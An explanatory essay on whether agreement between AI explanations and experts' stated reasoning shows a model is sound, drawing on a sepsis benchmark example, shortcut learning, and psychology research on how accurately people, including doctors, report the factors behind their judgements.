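# Checking AI Reasoning Against What Experts Say They Do

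## What the comparison with experts is meant to show

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model produces its outputs. Such explanations are needed because a modern model learns its own rules from data, in a form that people cannot simply read. Researchers often check an explanation against human expertise. They ask physicians, surgeons or astronomers which pieces of information, or *factors*, matter for a task, and then check whether the explanation names the same ones. *Agreement* is the degree of match between the factors the explanation attributes to the model and those the experts report. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give a typical reason to care about agreement: a radiologist who works with an AI system needs to know whether its diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features.

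*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores explanations by experts' criteria, illustrates the practice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two models correctly predict that a patient is at high risk. Model A cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress, while Model B cites a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C), a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a standard inflammation score. Patients are SIRS-positive if they meet at least two of four criteria, which cover temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells.

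Model B gets the high mark even though its prediction is no better than model A's, so the preference must rest on a guess about future patients. Physicians regard fever and a racing heart as signs of sepsis, whereas the expert criteria for this task count age as a risk only from 65 upwards. If model A really raised its estimate because the patient was 37, it probably learned an accidental pattern in its data and will fail where that pattern is absent. Havaldar and colleagues say cautiously that explanations that depart from expert reasoning *may* rely on spurious features. The evaluator concludes that model B, by contrast, uses the right information and did not reach its correct answer by luck.

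Evaluators have good reason to want more than a count of correct answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes models that succeed through a *shortcut*, a factor that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. One classifier recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

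Ordinary tests miss such things because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy example, a network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in certain corners. Shape, number of white pixels and position all give the right answer on such pictures, so a score on them can't show which rule the network follows. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes were moved. With a trustworthy explanation, an evaluator could tell the rules apart without having to think of the right new test.

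### Five things and one comparison

The step from "model B cites what physicians cite" to "model B looks at the right things" connects five things.

| | In the sepsis example |
|---|---|
| The real relation between factors and outcomes | How fever, heart rate, age and the rest bear on whether a patient develops sepsis |
| The expert's judgement | Whatever goes on in a physician who concludes that a patient is at risk |
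| The expert's report | The factors the physician names, here as a list of criteria |
| The model's computation | The arithmetic that turns the patient's record into "high risk" |
| The explanation read out of the model | The sentences about temperature, heart rate and SIRS |

The test directly compares only the expert's report with the model's explanation, but the evaluator wants to know about the model's computation and how the factors actually relate to sepsis. To infer both from a match, the evaluator has to assume that the explanation describes the computation, that the report describes the expert's judgement, and that this judgement follows the facts about sepsis. There is reason to doubt all three assumptions, some more than others.

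Expert judgement did best in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), a study of 2,484 encounters with critically ill emergency patients. In it, 59 physicians rated patients for sepsis on a scale from 0 to 100 within 15 minutes of arrival. Their overall impression, or gestalt, had an AUC of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 90% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

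Even this figure relies on the diagnosis at discharge as a stand-in for the facts, and stand-ins can be inaccurate. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use as the correct answer when they train a model. In the T-FIX sepsis task, a patient counts as high-risk only if the record shows a temperature of at least 38.0°C, along with evidence of infection and organ dysfunction. Model B's fever is therefore both a sign of disease and part of the definition of the right answer.

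The expert's report is less reliable. On the same emergency patients and the same 15 minutes of data, SIRS reached an AUC of only 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the physicians' gestalt. The score that model B cites therefore does not capture what the physicians were responding to. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* describes gestalt as a way of gauging all the information at once, with a focus on the subjective clinical impression. A patient's visible distress presumably contributes to that impression. If so, model A's odd remark is closer to bedside practice than its low mark suggests. The physicians in the emergency study did not say they reasoned with SIRS, so the gap in AUC does not show that anyone misreported their reasoning. But guidelines recommend SIRS and similar scores for screening, and an expert who has to list criteria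 is likely to use theirs. The sepsis specialists whom Havaldar and colleagues consulted remarked that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than rigid scoring systems.

An expert's *self-report* is what the expert says about which factors led to a judgement, or usually lead to such judgements. Some self-reports are *confabulation*, in which a person sincerely gives reasons made up from what seems plausible, without access to what happened. For example, a physician may cite fever as a reason for a diagnosis but would have reached the same conclusion without it. Psychologists have documented confabulation in ordinary people as well as professionals. Other self-reports are accurate but incomplete because they leave out *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully state. A physician who recognises sepsis from the doorway, for instance, may be unable to say how.

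People's stated reasons can even be a poor guide to their own judgements. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes attempts to make a language model reproduce the scores of nine experts. When an expert's explicit criteria or sample reasoning were added to the background information, the model often agreed with that expert less frequently. This may partly reflect how well the model uses written instructions, so the result is suggestive at most.

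The remaining link is between the explanation and the computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that are not separated in a test like the one on sepsis. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing the model's explanation with a human one. Agreement with experts is therefore a measure of plausibility, even if one hopes to learn something else from it. The distinction is easy to miss. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists "The model focuses on what a human would focus on" as an example of plausibility, although the sentence is literally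 about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg think human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Comparing model B's sentences with a list of physicians' criteria cannot show that the sentences misdescribe model B, because the comparison does not examine how model B arrived at its answer.

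Model A's explanation says that the patient appears visibly distressed, which Havaldar and colleagues use as their example of a claim with no basis in the data. The models in their sepsis task are given a series of measurements and medications. If no entry records distress, distress cannot have driven the prediction, so the remark discredits the explanation but doesn't show how the model reached its prediction. The age of 37 is different because a record can contain it and a model can use it, well or badly. More generally, an explanation that seems unreasonable may reflect a flaw in the model or in the method that generated the explanation, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes, citing earlier work by Gilpin and colleagues.

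The same doubt applies to model B, where it is much harder to notice. A language model trained on a lot of medical writing could produce a fluent sentence about fever and SIRS regardless of what caused its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. The pneumonia classifier supports this. A faithful explanation of its output would have cited a metal token, which any radiologist would have found absurd, and the developers would have learned what was wrong.

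### Soundness is not resemblance

Even if all the links held and the evaluator knew exactly which factors model B used, they would still need a standard for judging whether those factors were good. A model is *sound* if the factors it relies on are reliable, meaning they stay predictive when conditions change, and permissible, meaning the decision-maker may legitimately take them into account.

A factor can be reliable without being permissible, and the reverse. The metal token is unreliable, though nobody would call it unfair. An applicant's country of birth might predict loan repayment year after year and still be impermissible to use in the decision, because applicants cannot change it. New data from other places and times can show whether a factor is reliable, but whether it is permissible is a question of law and ethics, however well it predicts.

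Neither demand requires working the way an expert works. That is a third property, and it is easy to add without noticing because experts are the most familiar example of sound judgement. Havaldar and colleagues, for instance, describe their problem as evaluating whether a language model "thinks like an expert". Working like an expert is neither necessary nor sufficient for soundness, though it may be worth having in its own right for a user who has to follow and verify an explanation.

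A sound model can differ from the expert by using something the expert has missed. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and found that human players could learn them. Before that work, anyone comparing the program's reasoning with the players' own reasons would have counted those concepts against the program. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where the aim may be to improve on human performance, and a model that copied the human decision rule would defeat that aim.

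The emergency study is a more modest example. It included a regression model that chose its own variables from the clinical data. Using the data available at 15 minutes, the model reached an AUC of 0.84, which was lower than the physicians' but much higher than those of SIRS and the other standard scores, all between 0.66 and 0.67. Forcing the model to follow the SIRS criteria would have brought its reasons closer to the textbook but made it much less accurate.

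A model that resembles experts but reasons unsoundly is more dangerous than a sound model that doesn't resemble them, because it does better in the comparison. For example, a hiring model that learns from past decisions can absorb impermissible preferences from the people who made them, such as a preference for men. The more closely the model resembles their judgement, the more of that preference it will reproduce, and the recruiters are unlikely to mention the preference when they report how they decide.

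On reliability, sepsis again provides the example. The Epic sepsis model is one of the most widely used in US hospitals and recalculates a patient's risk every 20 minutes. Its purpose is early warning, since prompt treatment saves lives. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and varied which predictions they counted:

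- With all predictions up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only those from before any sign that clinicians had begun to act, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it was 0.47, no better than chance.

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the formal criteria. Early records also contain less information, which could account for some of the drop, and Kamran and colleagues ran further analyses to adjust for that. Their main concern is label leakage, in which a model can appear accurate because it picks up signs of a diagnosis that clinicians have already begun to make. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*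 (2024) that she suspects some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

The expert criteria in T-FIX include this factor. One of the nine items for sepsis is an order for antibiotics or blood cultures within the first two hours, because it signals that a clinician suspects serious infection. A model's predictions could rely on such orders, and its explanations could be perfectly faithful and get full marks for agreement on this item, yet physicians would learn only what they already suspected. The physicians who approved the item were right about the medicine, since a colleague's antibiotic order is good evidence of infection for a doctor who takes over a patient. But the order is a shortcut when it is used in an alarm that is supposed to go off before anyone has thought of antibiotics.

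## How people explain their own judgements

An evaluator who marks a model against physicians' criteria assumes that physicians can say what influences their judgements. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption since the 1970s, mostly on students and members of the public making everyday judgements. In some experiments people's accounts of their reasons bore no relation to what had influenced them, and in others the accounts were very accurate. Accuracy depended largely on what the experimenters asked, when they asked it, and whether people expect the influential factor to matter.

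### Knowing the result but not the process

The best-known case against such accounts is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). If you ask someone for their mother's maiden name, the answer appears at once, but if you ask how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. They are conscious of the name but not of the memory search that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson propose that evaluating, choosing and solving problems work the same way. People know what they decided, what they were attending to and how they felt, but they cannot observe how a particular piece of information affected the decision.

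People who can't say how they retrieve a name will readily explain why they like a colleague or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson argue that they are judging what is plausible, not remembering what happened. Someone who has to say why they enjoyed a party considers why people generally enjoy parties, settles on "I liked the people", and perhaps checks that no one they strongly dislike was there. People get most of their theories about causes from the surrounding culture, but they can also draw on past experience or on a mere resemblance between cause and effect. Applying such a theory may feel like introspection. The resulting report is correct whenever the theory happens to fit the case, but Nisbett and Wilson hold that even correct reports don't come from observing one's own thinking.

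Their most famous evidence is an experiment with stockings, which they presented to passers-by in a shop as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality, and gave their reasons. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it and usually seemed to find the question strange.

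People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. A list of reasons can therefore leave out a factor that mattered and include one that did not.

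People's explanations were still unreliable when experimenters suggested the right factor. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the experimenters raised the possibility, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some target words, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

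Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also point out that a factor can make a choice four times as common without being the main cause of any one person's choice, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Comparing people with outside observers

A correct report doesn't show that the person looked inward, since a good theory of how people make such judgements would have produced the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson therefore want to compare the person's report with those of observers who have only the theory. If the observers are just as accurate, there is no reason to think the person has inside knowledge.

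Nisbett and Bellows ran this comparison in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe in the same article. Women read a long application file from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five things: whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

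The experimenters could calculate the real effect of each factor by comparing the average ratings of readers who had encountered it with those of readers who had not. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
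| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know that good grades count as a sign of intelligence, but fewer would guess that expecting to meet someone makes them rate that person more favourably. On the other three ratings, readers and observers agreed closely with each other and were equally wrong. Each correlation covers only five factors, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers given a general description of the situation.

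Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of this experiment with 96 management students. They asked half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. Across twelve combinations of factor and rating, reported and real effects correlated only 0.25 in the first group but 0.97 in the second. The two groups gave much the same reports (a correlation of 0.85), but their judgements differed. Students who had formed an impression as they read found the applicant nicer if she had spilled coffee, while those who memorised did not. This counts against the explanation that the memorisers could see into their own thinking better because they still had the details in mind. Beauvois and Cambon think that the memorisers had formed no impression, so when they had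 to rate the applicant they worked out their ratings from the same theories that they later gave as reasons. If they are right, a report can be accurate without introspection, because the judgement was based on the same theory as the report.

### Objections

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson's position was impossible to refute, because it counted incorrect reports as evidence and attributed correct ones to theories that happened to be right. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to the people reporting.

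The last point, which MacCoun explains in *In Search of Introspection* (1983), concerns the design of the experiments. Each reader in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment saw only one version of the file, so nobody could observe the effect of the spilled coffee, which is a difference between two groups of readers. Averages can also hide real influences. Suppose the coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less, by the same amount. The average effect is zero, so every reader who reports an influence looks mistaken, although all of them may be right about themselves. Smith and Miller reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data person by person and found small but significant correlations: readers who said a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Nisbett and his colleague Lee Ross replied that in real life we meet a warm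 instructor or a cold one, never the same instructor in both versions, so "life itself has a between design". That is a fair defence of the experiment's realism, but it doesn't address the problem with averages.

Studies that followed individuals through many judgements gave mixed results. MacCoun describes one by Wright and Rip in which 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges. People reported the influences on their own rankings significantly more accurately than their relatives could. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's beliefs about what affected their mood differed widely from what the records showed, and outside observers gave almost the same answers as the women. The results may differ because the students had the facts about each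 college in front of them, whereas nobody can see the causes of a mood.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of introspection. When a shared theory is true, people who introspect perfectly will give the same answer as people who merely apply the theory. This ambiguity affects the intelligence ratings but not the low correlations for the other ratings, which therefore provide most of the evidence.

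Later critics focused on how researchers measure awareness. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks reviewed three areas of research and argued that better measures reveal more awareness of influences that had seemed unconscious. They said researchers should ask promptly, ask about what drove the choice, and give people a fair chance to recall it. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted the point about measurement but thought the review understated the evidence for unconscious influence.

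Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers in the stocking experiment moved from left to right and waited to choose until they had seen the later pairs. If so, position affected the order in which people compared the stockings, and a shopper who said "this one felt finer" may have described the comparison correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the case, argues along these lines that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. It holds that only the process is a proper target of introspection, so failing to report a cause is not a failure to introspect. It adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or thinking back.

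This may well be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't show that people can accurately list the factors that influenced their judgements. An evaluator who wants to know whether age or fever changed a physician's estimate is asking about causes. A physician could describe every step of their conscious reasoning correctly and still leave out something that influenced it.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

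Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to get people to give explanations that could not be true. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

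Participants noticed the swap immediately in only about 13% of these trials. After adding the cases in which people later said they had suspected something, Johansson and colleagues counted no more than about a quarter as detected. In the rest, people explained why they had preferred the face in their hand. Some cited details, such as earrings, that belonged to the face they had turned down. These explanations were confabulation in the strict sense, since people had never made the choice they were explaining. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no research programme had taken up despite its fame.

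The researchers also compared these invented explanations with those people gave for their real choices, and found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swap and had not just been afraid to mention that something was odd.

The experiment shows that an explanation's fluency is no guide to whether someone is remembering their reasons or inventing them. The same applies to an expert's detailed and confident account. The experiment does not show that people also invent reasons for choices they did make. Someone who has to justify a photograph they didn't choose can do little but describe what is in front of them, while someone holding the one they chose may be remembering.

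### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but argued that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, the small store that holds current thoughts. In their model, someone who thinks aloud during a task puts those thoughts into words, while someone who explains afterwards has to retrieve them from long-term memory, which is slower and less complete, and will fill the gaps by inference if the question allows it.

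They found three things wrong with the questions in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed:

- People could often answer without consulting their memory at all. If an experimenter says that you took more electric shock than average and asks why, a plausible guess is the easiest reply.
- Some questions asked for information that had never been in memory, such as how the person would have reacted under other conditions, or why they behaved differently from a group they had never met.
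- The questions often came too late, when the relevant thoughts had already left short-term memory.

Reports that avoid these problems can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated the rule they were following on every trial. They departed from their stated rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Self-reports were also more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson suggested in one of their own examples, a puzzle by the psychologist Norman Maier that people solved after he set a cord swinging as a hint. People who reached the solution in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did.

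Ericsson and Simon's model also predicts that people's reports will have gaps, because steps that have become automatic through practice leave little in short-term memory to report, and people under a heavy mental load tend to stop talking. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought such reports reliable for what they contain but not for what they omit. By Ericsson and Simon's standards, a list of expert criteria is a weak kind of report, because it summarises many past cases and the experts draw it up long after judging them.

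*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) tested both kinds of report on 24 students. The students solved anagrams, added three-digit numbers in their heads, chose between gambles, and completed visual patterns known as Raven's matrices. They thought aloud during one task, worked in silence on another, and worked in silence on the rest but reported their thoughts immediately afterwards.

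When students had only their answer as a reminder, they reported 25% fewer thoughts for addition and 74% fewer for the matrices than they voiced when thinking aloud. In the addition task, they reported 82% fewer early steps but only 30% fewer final ones, which fits the idea that people remember their conclusions better than the steps that led to them.

When students could see the original addition problem again, they reported more thoughts than when thinking aloud, 13.3 per problem compared with 10.1. Russo and colleagues suspect that the students were reconstructing the steps one ought to take. This is plausible, because anyone who looks at a sum can say how to do it. But people doing mental addition might also be too busy to voice everything, so some of the additional thoughts may have been real, and there is no perfect record of thought to check them against.

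Thinking aloud also changed how well the students did. Compared with working in silence, it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points for the gambles and lowered it by 14 for addition. Ericsson and Simon's theory had not predicted the change for the gambles. An expert who thinks aloud may therefore give a more accurate account, but of a slightly different judgement from the one they would have made in silence.

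### A more favourable test

The most encouraging results come from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They address several of the old objections by following each person through many choices and analysing individuals separately, while still including observers.

American adults made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, including its size, the quality of the kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. These ratings are their *stated weights*. Morris and colleagues then estimated each person's *used weights*, which are how much each attribute mattered according to a statistical model fitted to the person's choices. In the standard model, a home's value is the sum of its nine attribute scores, each multiplied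 by its weight, and the person picks the home with the higher value. The researchers also fitted simpler methods, such as deciding on one attribute alone, because some people don't consider every attribute. Only 40% of participants behaved as the standard model assumes, although earlier research had applied it to everyone.

For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between stated and used weights across the nine attributes. The correlation averaged 0.80. It averaged 0.86 in a second study, in which each person got a fresh set of homes, and 0.57 in a third, in which participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

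Specialists had not expected this result. The researchers described the homes study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32.

About half the participants in the homes studies, and 15% in the film study, had used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

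The study also included a more demanding version of the observer comparison. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a general description, but Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid observers for accuracy. The participants got no bonus, yet their average correlation was still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which counts as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's criterion.

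The participants' accuracy might not come from introspection, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. A participant may know from experience that they hate small homes, and Nisbett and Wilson always allowed for this kind of private knowledge. Two findings count against that explanation: people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar in age and background to the participant did no better than other observers. For someone who wants to use the reports, the source of the accuracy matters less than the fact that participants supplied correct information that an attentive outsider could not.

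This finding may not fully carry over to physicians. The participants were lay people making choices of taste, with no right answer. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson conceded in 1977 that alerting people in this way might make their reports accurate, although MacCoun found no significant benefit from instructions to attend carefully or to think aloud. The table also named every factor, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly.

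The correlation also covers only the nine attributes in the table. The researchers randomised which home appeared on which side, so someone with a slight habit of favouring one side could still have reported their nine weights almost perfectly. The stocking experiment was about this kind of influence, so the two findings are compatible. People may know quite well how they weighed the factors they were considering while knowing little about anything else that swayed them.

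### When a report is more likely to be accurate

The experiments point to some conditions that favour accuracy:

- The influential factor is easy to notice and a plausible cause, and there are few other plausible candidates that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the order in which they saw things, events that failed to happen, and other people's posture and tone of voice, for which we have few words. A physician should find it easier to report the influence of a temperature on a chart than that of the way a patient was sitting.
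- The person reports on one particular case, during the judgement or right after it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that explanations would become more stereotyped with time, as people forget details and theories take their place.
- The question is about what the person was considering. Questions about why they reached a conclusion, or what they would have concluded if the facts had been different, invite theorising.
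- The person judged by an explicit rule, and the report states that rule. This is one reason to expect professionals to do well on factors they learned in training, provided that they really follow their training.

Confidence, detail and a talent for self-knowledge are not reliable signs that people have explained their own judgements accurately. In the study by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not predict it from reasoning ability, attention, experience or people's ratings of their own self-insight. Evaluators who want to know whether a particular expert's report is accurate have to collect that expert's judgements and compare them with the report.

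## How closely experts' stated factors match the ones they use

Morris and colleagues estimated the weights home renters used from a series of their judgements, a method psychologists call *policy capturing* or judgement analysis. The renters' stated weights matched their used weights well, with an average correlation of 0.80. The correlation for British doctors was somewhat lower, at just under 0.70, and it is not easy to tell how much of the shortfall comes from poor self-knowledge and how much from the method.

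### How the method works

The model is usually a multiple linear regression. For a doctor who rates how likely they would be to prescribe a drug, it looks like this:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

J is the doctor's rating, x₁ to xₖ are the patient's values on k factors, and e is whatever the factors leave unexplained. The regression finds the values of b that make the squared errors as small as possible over all the cases. Since cholesterol and age come in different units, researchers usually convert each b into a standardised weight:

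βᵢ = bᵢ × (standard deviation of xᵢ) ÷ (standard deviation of J)

These are the used weights. A used weight of 0.38 for cholesterol means that when cholesterol rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the rating rises by 0.38 of its own standard deviation.

The equation assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the values of the other factors, and that equal steps along a factor count equally, so a rise in cholesterol from 6.5 to 7 matters as much as one from 7.5 to 8. It also assumes that the doctor follows one policy throughout. A regression can reproduce the pattern of a doctor's judgements even if these assumptions don't describe how the doctor reached them.

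The weights estimated from experts' decisions also depend on the cases they are given. If every patient in an experiment had the same cholesterol level, cholesterol would get no weight, even for a doctor who always checks it before prescribing. A doctor who rates cholesterol's importance from memories of ordinary patients may therefore describe their usual practice accurately but not match the weight estimated in the experiment.

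Correlated factors cause more trouble. If feverish patients nearly always have a fast heart rate too, it is hard to tell from a regression which of the two a doctor responds to. When two factors correlate at ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is only 1.04 when ρ is 0.2 but more than 5 when ρ is 0.9. In a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, a standard analysis suggested that judges used at most three factors when the factors were correlated, but the same judges used between nine and eleven when the factors were independent. Claims that experts rely on very few factors therefore deserve some suspicion if they come from real cases, where factors are often correlated.

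### Doctors deciding whether to prescribe

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, avoided the last problem by using invented patients. The first study involved 35 general practitioners from in and around Plymouth, with an average of nine years in general practice. Each did two or three prescribing tasks, on drugs to lower cholesterol, drugs to prevent migraine, and hormone replacement therapy (HRT). In each task, they saw 130 patients on a portable computer, described by 13 factors that barely correlated with one another, and moved a bar between 0 and 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe. After each task, they rated every factor from 0 to 10 for how much it had affected the decisions they had just made. About ten months later, most of them judged the first 30 patients again.

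| | Cholesterol | Migraine | HRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33 | 34 | 12 |
| Average correlation between stated and used weights | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Variation in ratings explained by used weights | 42% | 64% | 47% |
| Variation in ratings explained by stated weights | 21% | 36% | 27% |
| Average correlation between first and second ratings of the same patients | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

So the doctors knew something about their own judgements, but their stated weights explained only a little over half as much of the variation as the regression did. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because it was fitted to the same ratings it then explained. However, Harries notes that in earlier research regressions also predicted new judgements better than stated weights did. In a study by Kirwan and colleagues of 89 doctors assessing rheumatoid arthritis, a model that gave every factor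 the same weight described the judgements of 49 of the doctors better than their own stated weights did.

The errors went mostly in one direction. On each task the regression found an average of four factors with a detectable effect, and never more than eight for any doctor, while the doctors said they had used many more. These are some of the figures for the 33 doctors who did the cholesterol task:

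| Factor | Doctors who said it had a bearing | Doctors for whom it had a detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| Hypertension | 31 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Smoking | 29 | 14 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 27 | 6 |
| Age | 25 | 10 |
| Sex | 24 | 5 |

"Detectable" means statistically distinguishable from zero. With 130 patients and a typical fit on this task, a used weight has to reach roughly 0.14 to be detectable, so the right-hand column misses weak influences and four is a minimum. But the strictness of the test can't explain the whole discrepancy. The doctors gave family history an average rating of 6.2, not far below the 8.7 they gave cholesterol, but the average used weight was 0.06 for family history and 0.38 for cholesterol.

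Harries's comparison of the sizes of the stated and used weights is less convincing. After converting the ratings to the same scale as the used weights, Harries found that the stated weights were nearly always larger on average. But the conversion treats the ratings as if they accounted for all the variation in a doctor's judgements, while the used weights on the cholesterol task account for 42% of it. Even a doctor with perfect insight would therefore appear to overstate every factor by about half. The correlations don't have this problem because they don't depend on scale.

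When Harries plotted ratings against used weights, the points formed a triangle. Factors with low ratings almost always had small used weights, while factors with high ratings had anything from large to negligible ones. Doctors were therefore fairly reliable when they said a factor did not matter, but much less so when they said it did. So a model can differ from what these doctors said and still match what most of them did, as it would if it gave no weight to family history.

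### Agreement on paper

The doctors also agreed with one another more in the weights they stated than in the weights they used. Harries predicted each doctor's rating of every patient, once from the doctor's stated weights and once from the used weights, then measured how well the doctors' predicted ratings agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). On the cholesterol task, agreement was 0.62 with stated weights and 0.46 with used weights. On the HRT task, it was 0.63 and 0.53. Chaput de Saintonge and Hattersley had found something similar among doctors who prescribed antibiotics for ear infections.

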